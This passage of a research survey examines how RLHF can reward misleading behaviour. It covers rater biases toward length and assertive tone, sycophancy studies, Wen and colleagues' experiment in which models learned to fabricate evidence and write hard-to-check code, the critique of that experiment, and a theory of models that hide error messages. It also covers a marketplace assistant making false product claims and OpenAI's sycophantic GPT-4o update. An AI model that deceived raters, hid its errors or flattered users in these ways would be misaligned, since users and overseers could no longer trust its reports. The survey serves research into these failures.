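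The rating criterion in training therefore deliberately differed from the underlying goal. As a result, InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when they could lead to harm. When asked for toxic text, it produced far more than GPT-3 did. Truthfulness still improved in some respects. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters could check these answers against the text, which may explain why this kind of truthfulness improved even though it ranked second.

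As an exception, the evaluation instructions let raters favour a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, the instructions told raters to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. This still left a lot to their judgement, and they usually couldn't see who had made the request or why.

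Instructions to raters can also have too strong an effect. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their telling raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Raters probably rewarded hedges in general, and the reward model learned to do the same.

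### Anthropic's looser instructions

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues mostly let raters decide what "helpful" meant. The raters chatted with a model about anything they liked and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which gave the researchers data on what to avoid. The raters wrote the requests themselves, so they knew what they wanted, whereas OpenAI's raters usually had to guess what a customer had meant.

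Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose raters by spot-checking how well they wrote, on the theory that people who hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. Early on, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. When the researchers later checked the raters' choices, they agreed with only about 63% of them, a rate they called poor. OpenAI's 73% isn't directly comparable, because it measures agreement among raters. Bai and colleagues also found that agreement was a poor measure of rater quality, since people who discussed harder topics often had lower agreement scores.

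Despite the noisy choices, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Fitting a model to tens of thousands of choices averages out random errors, but not mistakes that most raters make in the same direction.

Made-up web links were one such mistake. Anthropic's longer instructions told raters to check specific claims and to distrust links, because the model had no internet access and often invented them. Raters still often preferred answers with links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, it scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of how US presidential elections work far above an honest "I don't know". The researchers wrote both answers themselves, so the result may partly reflect how little the wrong one resembled the training data.

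### Length

Training on ratings tends to make answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the apparent improvement was just extra length. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons. In the first, WebGPT, human annotators had compared long answers to general questions. The second used upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange. The third, RLCD, consisted of conversations in which a program had generated a better and a worse reply.

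The researchers grouped answers into 20-token ranges of length and compared the average reward in each group before and after training. Answers in a group are similar in length, so any rise within a group comes almost entirely from other changes. On WebGPT, total reward rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that came from rises within groups.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that only measures how close an answer is to a chosen target length:

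reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The win rates below are against the same model before reinforcement learning.

| Comparisons | Average length before and after normal training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal reward model | Win rate, length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human ratings) | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange (upvotes) | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
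| RLCD (generated by a program) | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length therefore did about as well as a reward model fitted to preferences. However, language models simulating human annotators decided these win rates, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these simulated annotators may also favour length. Such a bias can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, the answers were longer than those from the model trained on the formula (141 tokens against 118), but they won only 48% of the time. Training for length must have changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

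Raters may be right to prefer longer answers, because a more complete answer usually needs more words. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the comparisons, which could easily reflect real differences in quality. But the fitted reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model learned little from most of the comparisons, and most of its confident predictions favored the longer answer, including many of the wrong ones. Much of the problem therefore came from fitting the reward model rather than from the ratings.

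Singhal and colleagues tried several corrections for length bias, but none worked on all three datasets. When they subtracted a penalty for length, training failed on two datasets because the reward stopped rising. On the third, answers became shorter but beat those from normal training only 44% of the time. They also balanced the data by dropping comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than chance. It worked well on Stack Exchange, where the resulting model wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257 and its answers beat those from normal training 57% of the time. The Stack Exchange data presumably contained other signs of quality that a reward model could learn once length no longer helped.

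### Assertive tone

Raters' mistakes are easier to show when an answer has an assertive tone, because someone can check whether the confident claims are true. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first examined what an overall score measures. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) from 1 to 5 by their own standards. A second group checked each text for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the information in the request lowered it much less.

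In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either assertive or cautious. Crowdworkers marked the errors in these answers, and the researchers carefully marked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, with more missed in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for false claims.

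This is a rater's error, because the same people misjudged something that has a correct answer. The researchers' own labels are an imperfect standard, which they describe as a useful estimate. But the overall scores fit the same pattern, with perceived quality correlating at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity of language. Some of the higher ratings may be deserved, since a model might sound more confident when it has a good answer. Raters can also miss real information in a feature such as complexity. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed with complexity.

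Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that training makes this worse. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. The two models differ in size, data and developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, but it does show that an answer can score well without sounding as assertive. InstructGPT's hedging suggests that a developer can push raters the other way with a single instruction and end up with a model that is too cautious.

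### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2. When users questioned an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

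To see whether ratings encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated views. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the raters' choices, with the difference in score split into a weighted sum of these features:

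rA − rB = w1f1 + w2f2 + … + w23f23

Here f is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weights show what raters seemed to reward. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters fitted to the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Optimisation can still amplify a preference this small, just as it can turn a 55% preference for longer answers into one of 88%.

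Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. The regression includes truthfulness as a separate feature to account for this, but GPT-4 labeled which answer was more truthful. If it mislabeled cases where the agreeing answer was also the correct one, some of the raters' preference for correct answers would be counted as a preference for agreement.

A second test removed this ambiguity by using 266 misconceptions, where agreeing with the user is always wrong. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

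These percentages describe a reward model, not people, and the researchers deliberately made the test hard by using the agreeing answer that a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096. The 95% is also partly due to the bare correction telling users they were wrong without saying why.

Sharma and colleagues then showed crowdworkers the agreeing answers and the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the false belief, so the agreeing answer didn't flatter them. They also had no internet access or other way to check facts. At least in this test, some raters chose sycophantic answers because they couldn't tell they were false.

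### How training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model agree more. The direction depends on the covariance between agreeing and the learned reward, taken over the answers that the starting model gives. If a model agrees with a certain user with probability p, the first effect of lowering β from a very large value is

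change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × (average reward when agreeing − average reward when not agreeing) / β

A small amount of training increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average, even when the highest-scoring answer is a correction.

Suppose a user is wrong and the starting model agrees half the time, which always earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it corrects the user. Nine in ten corrections are clumsy and earn 0, and the rest are excellent and earn 2, so the average correction earns only 0.2. Under the exact formula for the optimum, light training (β = 1) raises agreement from 50% to 62%. Heavy training (β = 0.25) with the same reward model lowers it to 15%, because most responses are now excellent corrections. If raters couldn't recognise the excellent corrections, heavy training would have made the model even more sycophantic.

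Real results are similarly mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of n answers from an earlier model, two kinds decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

Later work attributes less of the sycophancy to preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three sets of comparisons, including Anthropic's, and takes into account whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This suggests that some apparent sycophancy in the ratings comes from raters correctly rewarding agreement with users who are right.

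*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares preference data with the example answers that models imitate earlier in training. It finds a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, then measures how strongly the training data aligns with it. The two kinds of data had similar levels of sycophancy, except for OLMo 3, where the preference data scored higher. But this only measures how sycophantic the examples are, and optimisation can still amplify a tendency that is equally strong in both kinds of data.

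A third result suggests that cleaning the data may not be easy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model on about 75,000 comparisons from a large preference dataset produced the full level of sycophancy, even with over 70% of the data removed at random. The paper concludes that the signal is spread thinly throughout the data and that simple filtering won't remove it. But random removal is a weak test of that conclusion. It shows that the data repeats the same signal many times, but a filter aimed at comparisons where the user is wrong might do better.

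### Corrections beyond length

One simple way to reduce sycophancy is to change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Answers chosen with this version of the reward model were less sycophantic than those chosen with the ordinary one. But the added exchange can't help the reward model recognise falsehoods it never learned to detect. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers sampled 4,096 answers at a time from a model told to be sycophantic and kept the highest-scoring one. About 75% of the answers chosen with the ordinary reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those chosen by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

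Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy while keeping the model as close as possible to the one normal training would have produced. The penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that was already sycophantic could stay that way.

Developers can also ask raters for separate scores, so that a pleasant style can't hide a factual error. OpenAI's raters already marked some problems separately, such as made-up information and harmful advice. Hosking and colleagues mention methods that split a preference into several features, or score individual passages, before combining the results. But in their own experiment, a bad overall impression affected a score that was supposed to be independent. When they showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different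 request, the crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although its facts were no worse. The researchers think precise instructions, more examples and a trained group of raters would partly help.

Raters who work under the same conditions may also share a bias that checks based on agreement can't remove, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out. InstructGPT's data was almost entirely English, whereas *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an open set of human preferences covering diverse tasks and languages. Broader data helps with gaps in coverage, but raters in any language can still miss a confidently stated falsehood.

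Other researchers correct the reward model after fitting it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five style biases, including length, the number of paragraphs and exclamation marks. This approach is difficult because such lists keep growing, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines biases that persist in reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias shifts optimisation pressure elsewhere. For example, a model that can no longer gain reward by writing more might start to sound more certain. A developer who corrects for length should therefore also check whether the answers have become more assertive or more agreeable.

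## Reading questions and programs that raters cannot fully check

If raters approve more of a model's answers after training, the answers may be better or merely more convincing. It is hard to tell which when the model is giving advice or writing a story. If a task has known correct answers, researchers can hide them from the raters, train the model on something close to human approval, and then check both the model's answers and the raters' verdicts against the correct ones.

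Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied RLHF on reading comprehension and programming tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 as evidence that standard RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without any developer intending it. Other researchers have since examined the code and dispute that interpretation.

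### Approval measured against an answer key

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Several people working without a time limit had determined the right answers. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

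The researchers started with two 7-billion-parameter models that they had trained to imitate example answers. For the reading questions, they then ran reinforcement learning with two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on answers and the arguments for them. The general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, raters mostly judged a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63). True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

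People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after reinforcement learning. For reading, 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question and could look at the passage, which would take about 15 minutes to read in full at an ordinary pace. For programming, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced an answer.

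| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increases. The figures of 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points in Wen and colleagues' summary come from the first and last rows.

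An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two options, although raters could also say they were unsure, which counted as rejecting the model's answer. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the decline, because the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

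### How wrong answers got past the raters

Before reinforcement learning, the reading model often made obvious errors, such as defending one answer at the start and the other at the end, or inventing evidence unrelated to its choice. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence fitted its argument. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could fool even a rater who looked them up.

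The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which were similar to the tests the model had been rewarded for passing. On one problem, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but every test the rater wrote. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the rater's first test, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

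Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier fitted to the model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but this one did little better than guessing.

In an appendix, the researchers replaced the flawed rewards with accurate ones, rewarding the reading model for choosing the right answer and the programming model for passing all the tests. Correctness improved, which suggests that their training procedure could work when the reward was right. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose much less than under the flawed rewards. But when people judged a sample of 160 questions, approval rose only slightly or even fell. Training didn't reward the reading model for explaining its answers well, so raters often found its arguments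 unconvincing and said they were unsure. A developer who compared the two kinds of training by approval alone could easily have chosen the one that hadn't improved the answers.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran this experiment as a first step towards building on it. Their trained models chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that came with the code already chose B for 88.5% of questions. They describe what they found next in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), published in the ICLR blog track.

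During reinforcement learning, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it couldn't check an answer against the text. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the stories, so it could only learn which arguments tended to accompany a favourable verdict.

The language model being trained saw little of the story, because the code cut the text off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened versions didn't. This is an AI's estimate, but GPT-4o chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when it had the full text, so it understood the questions well enough. Because the model being trained usually couldn't know the right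 answer, and its reward couldn't identify it, training could teach it little except how to argue.

They then repaired the setup with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters that can process much longer texts, and gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. The language model now had to reason before answering instead of naming its answer first. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions to make it judge correctness and distrust any quotation that a check hadn't matched to the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In their rerun of the original setup, predicted reward had risen while accuracy fell somewhat.

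Because they had changed several things at once, they also ran an ablation that kept the new model and instructions but removed access to the full stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the stories accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original setup, so the fall must have depended on the older model or its instructions, and they didn't test which. This doesn't fit well with their summary, which attributes the problem entirely to the missing text.

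Chandna and colleagues also test for a narrower failure than the one Wen and colleagues reported. They count a run as a failure if predicted reward rises while accuracy falls. In the original study with human raters, accuracy stayed roughly level and people accepted more wrong answers. A model whose accuracy stayed at chance could still have learned to argue more persuasively, and only human raters could show whether it had.

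Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the task-specific reward model, though they see no reason why that model wouldn't have the same problems. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had an academic budget.

For programming, they inspected the code and checked the starting model but ran no full training. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off for length, and programs were limited to 384 tokens. They suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be harder for people to read. Neither headline figure therefore comes from the setting they reran, though the general reward model had produced a similar rise of 23.5 points.

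### The reply

Wen and colleagues responded in the version of the critique posted on LessWrong in December 2025. They say the flaws in the rewards were deliberate, because the experiment was meant to show what happens when supervision is flawed. They still call the deception unintended, in the sense that they never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and earlier studies with QuALITY had also kept the story from their judges. On the shortened inputs, they say that common training software truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents.

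The point about time is reasonable but doesn't quite match the experiment, because a person with three minutes can search the passage for a quotation, while this reward model had no passage to search. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier work had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a debate between two models. The repaired reward model is given the whole story every time and has no time limit. Most paid raters work under conditions somewhere between those of the original and repaired reward models.

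The argument about cost is weaker, because a company that can't afford long documents would probably avoid asking questions about the parts it had cut off. Truncation also doesn't represent a weakness in human ratings, since it limits the information available to the language model.

There is a smaller dispute over whether the original paper disclosed that the reward model wasn't given the story. Chandna and colleagues say this wasn't mentioned anywhere. A table in the appendix does leave the story out of the reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, although that model saw part of it, so readers could hardly have known that the two models' inputs differed.

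### When looking better pays

Everyone in this dispute accepts that ratings can reward misleading answers. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out when this happens if the rater sees only part of what happened, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. The rater estimates the hidden part and compares the expected values. The theory otherwise assumes favorable conditions: the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the developer has unlimited comparisons, and the same events always look the same to the rater.

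Let G be the true value of what happened and Gobs the value that the rater expects after seeing the visible part. Ratings carry information only about Gobs, so training maximises its average. The rater's error on any one sequence of events is either an overestimate or an underestimate:

overestimation = max(0, Gobs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − Gobs)

The average of Gobs − G is therefore average overestimation minus average underestimation. If the behaviour that training selects does not have the highest average G, and the truly best behaviour does not have the highest average Gobs, then the selected behaviour has a higher average Gobs and a lower average G than the truly best one. Its average Gobs − G is therefore larger, so it must have more overestimation on average, less underestimation, or both.

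Lang and colleagues describe two failures. In deceptive inflation, the model gains by making its work look better than it is. For example, an assistant that installs software can send error messages where the user never sees them. In overjustification, the model gives up some real value to make good work more visible.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. If the assistant shows its messages, it succeeds 60% of the time and the rater always knows the result. If it hides them, it succeeds only 50% of the time, because it misses warnings it could have acted on. The rater then sees an empty log and assumes a 90% chance of success. Hiding the messages therefore has an average value of 0.5, but the rater estimates 0.9, which is 0.9 too high for each failure and 0.1 too low for each success.

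In a different situation, a quiet installation always works, but the rater gives the silence only a 70% chance of meaning success. The assistant can instead print a long log that proves it worked, at a cost of 0.1 in wasted time. The averages for both situations are:

| Choice | True value | Value to the rater | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show error messages | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
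| Hide error messages | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Install quietly | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Install with a long log | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Training favors the worse choice in both situations. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a model that hides its messages half the time before training would hide them 95% of the time afterward.

Whether the model has an incentive to hide error messages depends on how likely the rater thinks success is when the log is empty. If the rater's estimate were 50%, which is the true figure, the model would get more reward for showing the messages. It has an incentive to hide them if the estimate is above 60%. A high estimate may have been sensible at first, because a model that never hides errors produces empty logs only when nothing has gone wrong, but training can make it false by changing how the model behaves.

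A developer who knows what raters assume can sometimes correct for it. In the example, the 0.9 rating for an empty log averages the values of success and failure, weighted by the raters' belief that success is 90% likely. Raters give a visible failure 0, so a success must be worth 1. The developer could then score hidden failures 0, if someone keeps a record of what really happened. Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of correction can recover the true values in some situations, but in others the ratings leave them ambiguous no matter how many the developer collects. The correction also requires knowing the raters' beliefs, which is hard outside a worked example.

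The theory doesn't say how much raters overestimate in practice, so it can't settle whether the effects that Wen and colleagues measured are typical.

### A sales assistant that has the facts

The reading model usually had no way of knowing the right answer, so a model that has the facts makes a cleaner test. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used a simulated marketplace where an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer asks about a feature but can see only the prices. The assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or doesn't settle the question. The researchers created 1,200 scenarios of each kind and compared models before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction.

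| What the assistant's information says | Claims the feature is present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It is present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It is absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The last row matters most here because the assistant had the correct information and still told about two-thirds of customers the opposite, so missing information can't be the cause. Liang and colleagues stress that the increase was larger when the facts were unknown, but the difference is fairly modest. The odds of a false assurance rose about 21-fold when the facts were unknown and 16-fold when the feature was absent.

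They also wanted to know whether the model had become confused about the products or had stopped reporting what it knew. To estimate its belief, they asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to the answer "true". Their Bullshit Index compares this probability p with the model's explicit claim y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

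An index near 1 means the model's claims depend little on its beliefs. A consistently honest model scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because its claims depend on its beliefs just as closely but in reverse. After RLHF, the model made many more positive claims even when its estimated belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that it still tracked the facts fairly well but had become less committed to reporting them. A probability from a multiple-choice question is only a rough measure of belief, though it supports the simpler comparison with the facts that the assistant held.

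An AI model decided what the assistant had claimed. That is less of a problem here than for vaguer judgements, because it is usually clear whether a reply says that a phone supports 5G. When people labelled subtler forms of misleading language for the researchers, they agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The AI judge matched their majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases.

The marketplace was designed so that customers couldn't check the claims, and the training rewarded their satisfaction before they had used the product. It is therefore closer to the example of the hidden error messages than to paid annotation in which raters are told to verify facts. A company that collected ratings after customers had received their purchases would instead be rewarding satisfaction with what they received.

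### What survives the dispute

The critique weakens the explanation more than the measurement. People who had the passage in front of them did accept more wrong answers after training, and the rerun doesn't contradict this. But the reading experiment no longer shows that the same would happen in a competently run RLHF pipeline, because its reward couldn't separate correct answers from wrong ones and its model mostly couldn't find the correct ones.

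The programming result has held up better. The reward depended on how the program behaved, though only on two easy tests, and about two-thirds of the problem descriptions were complete. In the forum version of their critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the truncation explained most of the effect. However, the training used a simple program instead of ratings, and a developer with the full set of tests would have used it. The result is more relevant to work where the available checks cover only the obvious cases.

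What a model learns seems to depend on whether it can earn a higher reward more easily by being right or by being persuasive. When the full stories were available, being right was the easier way, and accuracy rose by 23 points. The time and information a rater has therefore matter more than whether the reward came from people. Tools that help raters check a model's work, such as critiques written by another AI, are attractive for the same reason.

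The repaired model still gave wrong answers 28% of the time. Training may have made those answers more convincing while it made the rest more accurate. To find out, someone would have to show the model's wrong answers to people, as Wen and colleagues did. Developers who train on tasks with no objective test can run a similar check by mixing in questions whose answers they know and tracking whether raters approve wrong answers more often as training continues.

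## ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, with an added reward based on ratings from the chatbot's own users. It withdrew that version within days because the model had become too eager to please.

This account comes from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025). OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on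 impulse.

### Several changes at once

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including changes to how training used feedback from users, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

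OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It has also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that this happens broadly.

Training increases the total reward, so a new reward can weaken the effect of an old one without changing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.5 less than a candid one on the existing signals, the starting model gives each half the time, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the trained model gives the flattering answer 0.7% of the time. Adding a thumbs reward that favours the flattering answer by 0.3 shrinks the gap to 0.2 and raises that share to 12%. A second change that also favours it by 0.3 puts it ahead by 0.1 and raises its share to 73%. A developer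 who tested each change separately could therefore still be surprised by the combination.

Outsiders could see how the updated model behaved, but they can't check OpenAI's explanation for it. Neither post gives the weights of the reward signals, identifies the primary signal or reports results from retraining the model without one of the changes. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

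In its first post, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback, while in the second it blames several changes. The first post also says OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models, so the reward added in April may have been a new use of the same kind of data. Thumbs-up data may well have been the main cause, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it was.

### The tests before release

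Before a release, OpenAI ran safety tests and automatic evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experts on its staff talked to the model, and a small share of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had research projects on problems related to sycophancy, but its release process didn't test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

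The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. If users' approval had helped make the model sycophantic, users in the test would approve of it more. The evaluation of the summariser that copied its sources had the same flaw, because the raters who had rewarded copying also judged the finished model.

The technology news site The Decoder gives a less forgiving account. It reports that a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it to prioritise engagement. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether staff had identified the problem before release. The Decoder adds that the version OpenAI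 restored also had problems with sycophancy.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even small updates.

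Later changes relied more on experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes working with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, and reports 65–80% fewer responses that fall short of the company's desired behaviour. OpenAI also created a test for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. According to an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the testing report published with the model, language models grade the answers in this test against company policy. These tests measure answers against a written standard rather than by whether the user liked them, although OpenAI both sets the standard and reports the results.

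### How a thumb differs from a hired rating

A hired rater has to judge every answer in the batch, whereas users click only if they feel like it. Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering answer. For 900 of them it is slightly worse than a candid answer would have been, and the other 100 love it. If 1% of the first group click thumbs-down and 20% of the second click thumbs-up, the company records 9 thumbs-down and 20 thumbs-up, so most of the feedback is positive even though the answer was slightly worse for 90% of users.

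Users also tend to click soon after reading, before they have acted on the advice, and nobody asks them to consider how it might turn out. Hired raters don't see the consequences either, but they can follow instructions to consider them, such as how a resignation letter will look in six months.

Users also have a personal stake in the answer. This makes them attentive, and they may know facts about their situation that no annotator could guess. But it also makes them poor judges of some questions. Even hired raters tend to favour answers that agree with the person asking, and a user who asks "Was I wrong to shout at my sister?" is rating an assessment of their own conduct.

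The model also knows more about users who rate it than about paid annotators. Annotators are usually anonymous to the model, so the model can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Users describe their lives, worries and opinions in the conversation, and ChatGPT may remember earlier conversations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this lets a model learn different tricks for different people. Annotators who hold their own conversations with the model, as Anthropic's did, are more like users in this respect.

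### Manipulating the few who reward it

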